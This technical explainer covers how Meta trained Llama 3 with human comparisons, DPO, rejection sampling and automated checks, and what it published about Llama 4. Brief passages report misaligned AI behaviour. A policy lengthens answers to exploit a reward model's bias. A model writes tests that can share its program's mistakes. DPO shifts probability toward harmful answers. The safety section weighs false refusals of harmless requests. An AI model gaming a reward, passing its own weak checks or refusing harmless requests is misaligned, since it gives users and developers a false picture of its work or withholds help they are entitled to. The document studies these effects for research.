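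Another problem with using the top quarter is that reward scores may not be comparable across prompts. If the reward model tends to score answers to cooking questions higher than answers to legal ones, a cut-off across all prompts will favour cooking, however good the legal answers are.

Meta found a similar bias in a stricter filter for code. It used earlier versions of Llama 3 to check whether each rejection-sampled answer was correct and well written, and kept only those that passed both tests. Benchmark results fell at first because the filter had removed too many of the hardest prompts. Meta then revised the answers to some of the most difficult problems until they passed. In its general data, Meta also estimated each example's difficulty, and when removing near-duplicates it favoured the examples with the highest combined score for quality and difficulty.

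## Training directly on the newest comparisons with DPO

Rejected responses influenced SFT only through the reward model's selections. In the last training stage of each round, Meta used DPO to train the assistant directly on the comparisons, making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

### How the loss works

RLHF usually aims for a policy $\pi$ that earns a high reward but stays close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model that training starts from. A number $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away, measured as KL divergence. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, set out the standard solution, in which the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward:

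$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

A policy's own probabilities therefore imply a reward for every response. $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it disappears from the difference between their rewards. Putting that difference into the basic reward model loss gives the DPO loss:

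$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt with any earlier conversation, and $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses. $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the current policy generates the full response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same response. The reference model stays fixed while the policy changes. As before, $\sigma$ turns a difference into a probability.

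Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the two log ratios are +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The policy is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen response, and about a twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. The difference between the log ratios is 5, and multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 0.5. The implied probability that a person prefers the chosen response is 0.62, and the loss is about 0.474. When training began, the policy and the reference model were identical, so both log ratios were 0 and the loss was 0.693.

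The loss pushes the chosen response's log probability up and the rejected one's down with equal force. That force is 0.05 at the start of training and 0.038 in the example, so a pair has less influence as the policy learns it.

### Llama 3's settings and repairs

Meta used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the top of the 0.03 to 0.1 range that Pan and colleagues describe as common. It also changed the loss in two ways.

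The first concerns formatting tokens, such as the markers that open a message and end the assistant's turn. Because they appear in both responses, the loss pushes the probability of the same token up in one and down in the other. In the basil session, for example, the chosen one-sentence note and the rejected four-sentence note would both end with the same marker. If the downward push spreads to other answers, the model may fail to stop, and if the upward push spreads, it may stop in the middle of an answer. Meta saw both repeated endings and sudden stops, and suspected that this conflict was the cause. It left the formatting tokens of both responses out of the DPO loss.

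The second change deals with chosen responses that become less likely during training. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. Log ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one also differ by 5 and give the same loss of 0.474, but the policy is only 37% as likely as the reference model to write the chosen response. The lost probability goes to text outside the pair. *Unintentional Unalignment* calls this shift benign if the probability goes to equally good answers, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as answers with the opposite meaning. A catastrophic shift can occur even when training on a single prompt with one-token responses.

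More training may not reverse the fall in the probability of chosen responses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that, in its experiments, 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass through the data became even less likely in each of the next three passes. A modified loss that counteracts the fall more strongly as a response's probability drops reduced that share to 4.21%.

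Meta's remedy was to add an ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response, with a weight of 0.2:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$$

NLL stands for negative log-likelihood, which falls as the model becomes more likely to write the chosen response. Meta says the NLL term also helped preserve the desired format.

Meta doesn't say whether the SFT loss is summed or averaged over the tokens in a response, and the strength of this term depends on which. If it is summed, it pushes the chosen response's log probability up with a gradient of 0.2, four times the DPO loss's initial gradient. If it is averaged over the 284 tokens of a typical response, the gradient is only 0.0007. The choice could matter, since *Rethinking DPO* (2025) finds that too small a weight fails to stop the chosen response's log probability from falling, and too large a weight pulls the model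 far from the reference.

The extra term may also be less useful when the responses come from a very recent version of the model. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, added it to DPO on mathematics problems while regularly generating new responses from the model being trained. It did not help, which they attribute to the chosen responses keeping most of their probability without it.

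Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, can need other changes to DPO. In the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), plain DPO made such a model less accurate than it had been after SFT, though the same recipe did not harm a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. DPO helped the mixture-of-experts model only after the team switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly among the experts. Llama 3 is dense, so Meta would not have had this problem.

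### Why DPO got only the latest batches

Old comparisons can still be used to train the reward model to recognize bad answers, but DPO changes the policy's own outputs. Meta therefore ran DPO mainly on the latest batches of comparisons for each capability, which matched the current policy better.

DPO can also magnify a pattern in its data. Pan and colleagues prove that, if chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimizes the loss is

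$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

With Llama 3's $\beta$ of 0.1, the exponent is 10. If one style of answer is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, and another is equally common in both, then training to the minimum of the DPO loss would make the first style 1,024 times as likely relative to the second as it was before. Real training stops well before this point, but even a modest bias in an old batch could have a large effect.

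Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced an extreme case in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. They used DPO to train it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, and its average rose to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. DPO had taught the model to add more headings, and it went far beyond the three in the preferred answers. SFT on those same three-heading answers reduced the average to 4.4.

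Meta's newest comparisons were still slightly off-policy, because models from the previous round had written the responses, while DPO trained a new SFT model. The newest batches also came from the best models so far, so any benefit from using them could have come from the responses being better as well as from their being closer to what the new model would write.

### DPO or online reinforcement learning

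Meta tried PPO and reports that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests such as IFEval, which automatically checks requirements like word limits. Meta doesn't provide a table of results, describe its PPO set-up or say how much effort it put into tuning PPO.

The saving in compute is plausible because PPO has the policy write new responses throughout training and a reward model score them, while DPO reuses a fixed set, as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) explains. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, estimates that PPO takes four to eight times as much compute. Simplicity was another attraction. The Llama 3 team member quoted in Interconnects said that the loop of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO had performed best and also made results reproducible. Lambert commented there that DPO scales more easily but online RL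 can ultimately perform better.

Meta's claim that DPO performed better has mixed support. According to the review, the 2024 comparison found an 8% improvement from better preference data and only 2.5% from using PPO instead of DPO. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B scored 6.45 with DPO and 6.23 with PPO, but another small model scored higher with PPO, by 4.94 to 4.70. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows theoretically that either approach can outperform the other, depending on what the reward model and the policy can represent.

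Lanchantin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, ran a more informative test a year after the Llama 3 report. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B, they varied how often they replaced the responses used for training. Offline DPO used responses the starting model wrote before training. Semi-online DPO used a fresh copy of the model to write responses every few steps, and online DPO did so at every step. They also tested group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an online RL method that compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a public reward model scored the chat answers. The table gives scores in percent, with GPT-4o judging the two chat benchmarks.

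| Method | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Fresh responses made a much bigger difference than the choice between DPO and RL. The starting model wrote the offline responses, so they were on-policy at first, but the policy then changed while the data stayed the same. Llama 3 had the same problem within each round. Meta could replace its comparisons only between rounds, because people cannot judge new answers every ten training steps. A reward model can judge them that often, but it makes its own errors. In the online chat runs, answers grew longer as the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward longer answers. Online DPO on chat prompts alone also lowered the MATH-500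 score from 47.4% to 35.0%, while training on both kinds of prompt raised it to 57.3%.

By the end of 2025, the two approaches had become successive stages in some recipes. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes SFT followed by DPO and then online RL, and gives scores for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after each stage:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After online RL |
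|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |

Here DPO lowered the IFEval score and online RL raised it, the opposite of what Meta's account of Llama 3 suggests. The Olmo team rewarded its model for following instructions that a program could check, which is close to what IFEval measures, so the result does not contradict Meta's experience with PPO. It does show that DPO's advantage on instruction following depended on the rewards and data of the time. The team also found that online RL helped more after DPO than directly after SFT.

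### Are fresh pairs always better?

Other developers' experiments mostly support using the policy's own responses. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports better results when one response in each pair came from the model about to undergo DPO than when other models wrote both. In *CroCo* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model gained at most 1.7 points from DPO on another model's responses, and often gained nothing.

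The advantage can disappear if the model starts out weak. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the model's own responses with a static set written by various other models, and labeled both with the same automatic judge. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, in percent.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO on static pairs | After DPO on its own responses |
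|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr 7B after SFT | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Zephyr 7B after a round on static pairs | 20.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and only later benefits more from its own best answers. Zephyr seems to have reached the second stage after a single round. *InCo-DPO* (2025) similarly found that pairs from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B worked better than a model's own responses for training a basic Mistral model, but worse for training Llama 3 8B Instruct.

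The type of task may matter too. According to *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), on-policy data helps mainly on questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics, and makes little difference to creative writing and other open-ended tasks. That would limit its benefit to Meta, because most of Meta's comparisons concerned general English. However, the large chat gains in the study by Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that on-policy data helps with open-ended tasks too.

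These comparisons between static and on-policy data only partly test Meta's rule, because Meta's old pairs came from earlier versions of Llama 3, which were closer to the current policy than another developer's model would be. In Sun and colleagues' terms, the early Llama 3 rounds might have benefited from varied responses and the later ones from recent batches. Meta's newest batches also had some variety, since their responses came from several models with different training.

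### A better chosen response or a wider gap?

Meta's filter kept the pairs with the widest gaps in quality between the chosen and rejected responses, while its best models and its annotators' edits could make the chosen responses better. Pan and colleagues separated the two effects by using a reward model to sort responses into levels of quality and training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairings. Better chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval score by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gaps were similar, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical. *AIR* (2025) also found that pairs with high scores had an advantage of 9.35 points over pairs with low scores when the gaps were similar.

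Geng and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 3B, which was about as capable as the model itself, to answers from the weaker 1.5B version. Its average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2% to 63.4%, slightly above the 63.0% from training on a dataset that used much stronger models and GPT-4o as the judge. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers widened, up to a gap of about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. Improving the preferred answers stopped helping much once they were as good as the trained model's own.

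This threshold may explain part of the disagreement, because Pan and colleagues' lower levels could have included answers worse than those the model already wrote. The benchmarks also differ. Pan and colleagues based their main comparison on AlpacaEval, where style strongly affects scores, while Geng and colleagues averaged scores across knowledge, mathematics, code and other skills.

In one experiment, Geng and colleagues made an 8-billion-parameter model worse by training it to prefer Qwen 72B's answers to those of the 32B or 14B version. Both answers were far better than the model's own, and both became less likely during training. Meta's 8-billion-parameter model could have been trained on similar pairs, since annotators compared answers from the largest model. The preference filter would have removed many of the pairs that were closest in quality, and the added SFT loss would have pushed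 up the likelihood of the chosen answer.

Always taking the chosen response from one model and the rejected response from another creates a different problem. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that the policy can then learn to recognize the winning model's habits. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 40%. By their formula, a classifier that looks only at bullet points can identify the chosen response with an accuracy of

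$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|0.8 - 0.4| = 70\%$$

Training a 1-billion-parameter model on data from many models and an automatic judge raised its average score by 4.80 points, while training it on data from fixed pairs of models lowered the score by 0.14 on average. Llama 3's annotators could choose either model's answer, which weakens the shortcut. If the model that uses more bullet points won 70% of the time for unrelated reasons, the classifier's accuracy would fall to 58%. Comparing several models with different habits would weaken the shortcut further.

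### The loop from start to finish

In each of Llama 3's six rounds, Meta collected comparisons, trained the reward model, sampled and selected responses, fine-tuned the pre-trained model, ran DPO, averaged models and then deployed several of the resulting models for the next round of annotation. Fine-tuning the largest models took 8,500 to 9,000 steps, at the same learning rate as DPO.

In the averaging step, Meta combined models from runs with different data or settings by averaging their parameters. Meta did this for reward models, SFT models and DPO models, but gives no figures for how much it helped.

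Because every round restarted from the pre-trained model, DPO's changes to one assistant could reach the next only through the answers that assistant wrote.

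## Changes to the procedure for tools, images, languages and safety

The standard comparison works when each turn contains one answer, an annotator can read two answers in a few minutes and knows enough to choose between them, and no program could make the choice more cheaply. A question about a basil plant meets all these conditions, but one that needs a web search, a photograph or a 50-page contract fails at least one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta adapted the procedure for such questions.

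### Tools: judging one message at a time

Meta trained Llama 3 to use the Brave search engine, a Python interpreter and the calculation service Wolfram Alpha. To answer one question, the model may call a tool, read the result and call another before it replies. If annotators compared only the final replies, their choices would not show which step had gone wrong.

Meta therefore asked annotators to compare single messages. At each step, the annotator saw two candidate messages with the same conversation history and picked one. If both had major problems, the annotator edited one instead. The chosen or edited message was then added to the conversation, which continued from there.

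In an invented session, a user asks how much rain fell in Lisbon in October and whether that was more than usual. The first search returns 142 mm, and the second returns an October average of 100 mm.

| Step | Message A | Message B | Annotator's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for "Lisbon weather" | Search for "Lisbon total rainfall October" | Picks B |
| 2 | Reply that 142 mm fell, "probably more than usual" | Reply that it rained a lot | Edits A into a search for "Lisbon average October rainfall" |
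| 3 | Reply that 142 mm fell, 42% above average | Reply that rainfall was about average | Picks A |

Meta wanted to teach the model to call tools and to reason about their outputs, and the labels cover both skills. Annotators could not rank or edit the tool outputs. Meta doesn't explain this rule, but the assistant does not write those outputs, and an edited search result would have trained it on evidence the search engine never returned.

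In ordinary conversation, annotators edited the better of two answers to improve it, but in tool use they edited messages so that the conversation could continue. If 80% of messages are acceptable and errors are independent, only 33% of five-message sequences contain no serious error. With two candidates at every step, an annotator could complete all five steps without editing 82% of the time. In the other 18%, at least one step would have two unacceptable candidates.

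Thomas Scialom told Latent Space about a similar rule for code, called "teacher critic". When both programs are very bad, the annotator corrects the better one, which gives the model an example it could not have produced itself.

Meta first trained the model on synthetic examples of basic tool use so that annotators would have fewer edits to make. Earlier versions of Llama 3 wrote questions that needed a tool, the tool calls and the final answers. Meta filtered out around 30% of the single-step examples because the calls would not run or had formatting faults. Annotators then started with single-turn tool use, moved on to longer dialogues, and finished with data analysis and tasks that needed several tool calls. Some of these tasks needed more than three steps or involved a tool that returned nothing satisfactory. Meta also added easy questions with direct answers so that the model would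 learn not to search for everything.

Meta dropped rejection sampling for tools because it saw no gains on its tool benchmarks, but it doesn't explain the lack of gains. One possibility is that a reward model can't easily predict which of several plausible search queries will return the right page.

People also judged the finished model on 2,000 prompts involving code execution, plots and uploaded files. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 clearly beat GPT-4o on plots and on code tasks without files, but did worse with uploaded files. These results reflect the whole training process, so they can't show how much message-level annotation contributed.

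### Code and mathematics: when a program can check the answer

Scialom initially thought preferences were the wrong kind of data for code, because a program either works or doesn't, and a developer could pay people to write correct ones. His reasons for collecting preferences anyway were that people make mistakes when they write code, that they prefer some working programs to others, and that comparisons cost less and are easier to collect in large numbers.

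For many coding problems, Meta used automated checks instead of solutions or comparisons from annotators. Llama 3 wrote a solution and a set of tests, and Meta ran the tests and used other tools to check the code for syntax errors and poor style. If any check failed, the model received the error message and tried again. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. This process produced roughly one million training dialogues.

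Meta says that passing the tests only approximated correctness. The model wrote the tests as well as the programs, and after a failure it could change either one, so a wrong program could pass a test that shared its mistake. Many answers to real users also can't be run, such as pseudocode or a change to two lines of a larger program.

In mathematics, Meta kept generated solutions whose final answer was correct. A solution can reach the correct answer through incorrect steps, so Meta also trained reward models to judge individual steps. People mainly supplied the questions, which was a better use of their time than comparing solutions when the answer was already known.

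### Images: small errors and deliberate ones

Meta also added image recognition to Llama 3 but did not release these experimental vision models in July 2024. It released its first Llama vision models, with 11 billion and 90 billion parameters, that September. Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) describes several rounds of SFT, rejection sampling and DPO for them, with a reward model ranking candidate answers, but does not mention human ratings of image answers. The details below therefore apply to the experimental models and may not all apply to the released ones.

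Annotators compared two answers about an image on the seven-level scale. The answers came from a pool of the best recent models, which Meta updated weekly. Meta also asked annotators to correct inaccuracies in the answer they chose, because a small mistake can ruin an answer about an image. If a receipt shows a total of €48.20 and the better answer gives €43.20, changing one digit makes the answer usable. Meta left these edits optional because they took time that annotators could have spent on more comparisons.

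Meta created more pairs without annotators. It gave a text-only model a good answer from the SFT data and told it to insert a subtle error, such as a different object, a different colour or a mistake in a calculation. The original became the chosen response and the altered version the rejected one. If the original describes three cyclists passing a red van and the altered version describes two, both read equally well, so a model has to use the image to tell which is right. Meta also altered numbers and other visual details in rejected responses for the reward model, to make it base its scores on the image.

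The chosen response in such a pair is better by construction, so the label is reliable and easy to produce. However, a language model generated the errors, and they may differ from those a vision model makes. Meta's third source of pairs was closer to the policy and used responses that lost in rejection sampling as the rejected ones. These labels are less certain because a losing response may still be good.

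Meta started the reward model for images from the one for text and froze its language layers. Freezing them generally made the model more accurate, especially where it had to judge knowledge or writing quality. Meta also added a penalty on the square of the scores to keep them from drifting far from zero. The basic loss allows this drift because it depends only on the gap between two scores.

For images, Meta used rejection sampling to add explanations to existing datasets, many of which gave only a short final answer. The model wrote several explanations for each question, and Meta kept those that ended in the right answer. Meta dropped questions that the model rarely got right, because correct answers to those questions more often came with faulty reasoning. The reward model then chose the best of the remaining explanations.

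After DPO, Meta trained the vision models further on a very small set of examples that people or its best models had rewritten and verified. Meta reports that this significantly improved results in human evaluations without lowering benchmark scores, as long as the examples covered many tasks and training stopped early enough.

### A reference model that moves

For image DPO, Meta kept only recent comparisons and dropped batches that were too far off-policy, for instance because the underlying pre-trained model had since changed. It also made a change to DPO that it does not describe for text. Instead of keeping the reference model fixed, it moved the reference towards the policy every few steps by averaging their parameters:

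$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's, and $\alpha$ for the size of the move. Meta did not publish the value of $\alpha$ it used or the number of steps between updates.

Updating the reference lets the policy learn more from pairs it has already partly learned. For example, with a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a pair whose log ratios differ by 40 in favor of the preferred response, the gradient of the loss with respect to each response's log probability has a magnitude of only 0.0018. If the reference became an exact copy of the policy, both log ratios would return to zero and the magnitude would rise to 0.05, as at the start of training. A partial update raises it by less. Updating the reference also weakens the tie to the original SFT model, because the policy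 can now move away from it in stages.

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested updating the reference model during training, either partially at every step or by replacing it fully at intervals. In a toy problem, ordinary DPO shifted some probability to sequences outside the training pairs, the same problem that Meta's added SFT loss addresses in text. Updating the reference model made those sequences less likely and the chosen ones more likely. For Llama 3 8B, the best version scored 9.5 points higher than ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard.

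The benefit can be smaller. *TUR-DPO* (2026) tested a variant of DPO on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that a slowly moving reference raised the score on grade-school mathematics from 62.4% to 62.8% and on open questions from 44.7% to 45.1%. Meta says only that the change gave better results in human evaluations of its vision models. These results make it plausible that the change helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

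### Languages and long documents: expertise and reading time

For languages other than English, Meta collected comparisons made with its multilingual expert model and also had linguists and native speakers write some examples themselves. These examples were mostly open-ended requests like those people make in real life.

Annotators wrote 2.4% of the multilingual SFT data, or about 0.07% of all SFT examples. They also wrote the prompts for another 18.8% of the multilingual examples, which a model then answered. Multilingual data made up a larger share of the comparisons than of the SFT data. Together, these figures suggest that Meta used most of its scarce language expertise to write prompts and judge answers.

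Meta generally avoided machine translation, although it would have been cheaper, because translated text can sound unnatural and carry over biases about names, gender and culture. Translated tasks would also still reflect the concerns of English speakers. Meta made an exception for mathematics problems, because their wording is simple and it found few or no faults in the translations. Adding the translated problems brought strong gains on MGSM, a test of grade-school mathematics in several languages.

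Long documents were difficult to annotate because they take so long to read. The average long example in Meta's SFT data has 37,395 tokens of context, or roughly 28,000 English words. At 250 words a minute, an annotator would need almost two hours to read it before judging a response, compared with less than two minutes to read two ordinary responses of 284 tokens each.

Meta mostly used a model to write these examples. For questions about a document, it split the text into pieces of 8,000 tokens and had an earlier version of Llama 3 write a question and answer from one piece. It then trained the new model to answer the same question when given the whole document. For summaries, a model summarized each piece and then summarized the summaries. For code, Meta removed an important file from a project and asked the model which other files depended on it and what the missing code should be.

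A question written from one passage can usually be answered from that passage, so the piece-by-piece method teaches the model to find information more than to combine it. Meta also generated questions from the summaries, which required an understanding of the whole document. In its experiments, a mix with about 0.1% long examples gave the best balance between short and long tasks. Because these examples are so long, they make up about 5% of the tokens in the SFT data.

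Meta suspects that leaving long documents out of DPO did no harm because DPO ran for fewer steps than SFT and so was less likely to undo what the model had learned.

### System prompts: rules that last for a whole conversation

A system prompt can set a tone or role for the whole conversation, which an otherwise good answer may fail to follow. To teach Llama 3 to follow system prompts, Meta had annotators write their own and then talk to the models, judging whether the models followed the prompts throughout the conversation. Meta counted this data as general English and used it in every stage, from the reward model to DPO.

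In Meta's published example, the assistant is a cheerful meal planner for a family of seven. It should plan two or three days at a time, assume three if the user doesn't specify, reuse leftovers, and get the user's approval before providing a shopping list. Suppose one model plans the right number of days but adds the shopping list too early, and the other waits for approval but plans four days. The annotator can pick either, and the label won't record which rule each model broke.

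*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later project mostly by researchers at Meta, recorded the rules separately. Experts hired through the data company Surge wrote conversations and a checklist of up to 20 criteria for each. The researchers objected that reward models trained on comparisons need a vast amount of data, give scores that are hard to interpret and are prone to reward hacking. With a checklist, another model can test each criterion individually, and a developer can see which one failed.

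The system-prompt part of He and colleagues' benchmark has 507 conversations, averaging 11.2 turns and 9.8 criteria each. A response passes only if it meets every criterion. A model that met each of ten criteria 97% of the time, independently, would pass 74% of the time. The best model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5, passed 73.1%.

Experts can't write a checklist for every training prompt, so the team used a small set of expert-written checklists to train a model that writes new ones. It trained another model on human judgements to check responses against the checklists. Online RL with these checks raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick by 6.7 points on the full benchmark. The approach suits instructions that divide into separate requirements. It may be less suited to choosing the funnier of two stories, because a comparison may capture something that nobody wrote down.

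### Safety: two opposite errors

In its safety training, Meta tried to reduce both the violation rate, which is how often the model breaks a safety policy, and the false refusal rate, which is how often it refuses a harmless request. Neither rate means much alone, since a model that refuses everything has no violations but is useless.

Meta collected both harmful prompts and borderline ones, which resemble harmful requests but have a safe and helpful answer. One borderline example is a request for advice on how to steal the spotlight from a friend who always acts like the main character. Without such prompts, a model could reduce violations by learning to refuse anything that mentions stealing. Meta used a higher proportion of borderline examples in more difficult risk areas.

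Smaller models had more trouble telling the two kinds of prompt apart. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to be comparably safe. Meta also adjusted the safety data in DPO for each model size.

Most of the safety data came from people working for outside vendors, and Meta found that this data could contain errors and inconsistencies, especially where the policies were nuanced. Annotators needed to know Meta's own rules, which even a careful and well-educated person might misapply. Meta built AI-assisted annotation tools to support its quality checks, but it doesn't explain how they worked or how many errors they caught. Its experiments showed that the quality of safety data mattered more than the quantity.

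Meta wrote guidelines for the tone of refusals and had models and people rewrite older examples to follow them. Safety training in English did not carry over easily to other languages, so Meta collected separate data for each language, and some needed more than others.

Meta found that creating pairs whose two responses were almost orthogonal in an embedding space was particularly effective for DPO. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, or vector, and two vectors are orthogonal when their dot product $a \cdot b$ is zero. The two responses should therefore differ greatly in content, so a polite refusal and a curt refusal would make a poor pair.

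*Unintentional Unalignment*, a Princeton paper, helps explain why. It trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO to refuse a set of unsafe prompts more often. Each training pair held two of the model's own responses to a prompt, with refusals labelled as better. The model's refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and some of the probability that the chosen refusals lost during DPO went to harmful answers.

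The researchers predicted which pairs would cause this with a similarity score. Let $a$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen response, and $b$ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

$$a \cdot b - \lVert a \rVert^2$$

The score is zero when the two vectors are identical and $-\lVert a \rVert^2$ when they are orthogonal. Higher scores went with larger falls in the probability of the chosen response. The theory therefore supports using the kind of pair that Meta found effective, although Meta does not identify the embedding it used. The choice of embedding could matter, because comparing only the last internal vector of each response did not predict these falls.

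Ordinary human comparisons would supply few pairs with a clear contrast in safety. Only 18% of Llama 2's safety comparisons had one safe and one unsafe response. In the Princeton experiments, training on pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers lowered the refusal rate. Meta's wording suggests that it created contrasting safety pairs for Llama 3 instead of relying on two sampled answers to differ enough.

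Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the model's refusal rate. Adding an SFT loss to DPO, as Meta did, also kept this rate from falling, but choosing these dissimilar pairs raised it more. The experiment did not test whether the model also began to refuse harmless requests, the error that Meta's borderline prompts were meant to limit.

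## What Meta published about human feedback in Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 with a blog post and a model card. People could download two models, Scout and Maverick. Each uses 17 billion parameters per token, out of 109 billion in Scout and 400 billion in Maverick. A third, Behemoth, has nearly two trillion parameters and was still in training. Meta describes the post-training of Maverick and Behemoth in a long paragraph each, but doesn't mention annotators, comparisons or human feedback in either.

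Even the short April 2024 post on Llama 3 had given preference rankings some of the credit for the models' quality.

### Light SFT, online RL, light DPO

Llama 3 had no online RL, and each of its six rounds ended with DPO. For Llama 4, Meta used light SFT, then online RL, then light DPO. Meta doesn't say whether it repeated this sequence in rounds.

Meta made the change because SFT and DPO can "over-constrain the model". A constrained model explores less during online RL and ends up less accurate, particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics. RL can only reinforce answers that the model writes. Suppose an unusual method would solve a hard geometry problem, and the model tries it in 10% of its attempts. In 16 attempts, the model has an 81% chance of using the method at least once, and RL can then make the method more common. If heavy SFT on textbook solutions first cuts the method's share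 of attempts to 0.5%, that chance falls to 8%.

Meta's reason for also blaming DPO is less clear, since DPO comes after RL in the new sequence and can't restrict exploration that has already happened. Meta may have tried DPO before RL in earlier experiments, or it may have had repeated rounds in mind. It published no figures for either stage. Olmo 3 found that online RL worked better after DPO than directly after SFT, so Meta's finding may depend on its own data or on how much DPO it used.

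To keep SFT light, Meta used Llama models to judge which examples were easy, and removed "more than 50% of our data tagged as easy". This could mean more than half of the easy examples or more than half of all the examples. Meta also says it pruned 95% of the SFT data for Behemoth, compared with 50% for the smaller models, which supports the second reading. Meta doesn't say how many examples it started with.

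Easy examples teach the model little, because it can already answer them, but training on them still pushes it towards one way of answering. This is a plausible argument for the filter, though Meta doesn't state it explicitly. The filter may also have reduced human annotators' influence. In Llama 3, annotators mostly worked on everyday English, and Meta used their prompts to generate SFT examples. If the Llama judges rated everyday requests as easier than mathematics problems, the filter would have removed more of the examples that began with an annotator's prompt. Meta doesn't break down what it removed.

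### What scored the answers during RL

Meta also chose harder prompts for the RL stage, which it says brought "a step change in performance". It alternated between training the model and using the updated model to filter the prompts, keeping only those that were still of medium or high difficulty.

Meta gives two further details about Behemoth that hint at how it scored the model's answers. It measured prompt difficulty with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and it dropped prompts with "zero advantage" during training. An answer's advantage is how much better it scored than expected. Meta doesn't name its RL algorithm, but in GRPO, for example, the expected score is the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

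Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem, and each attempt scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong:

| Right answers out of 8 | Average score | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 3 | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

If three of the eight answers are right, training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If none or all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, so dropping it saves computation.

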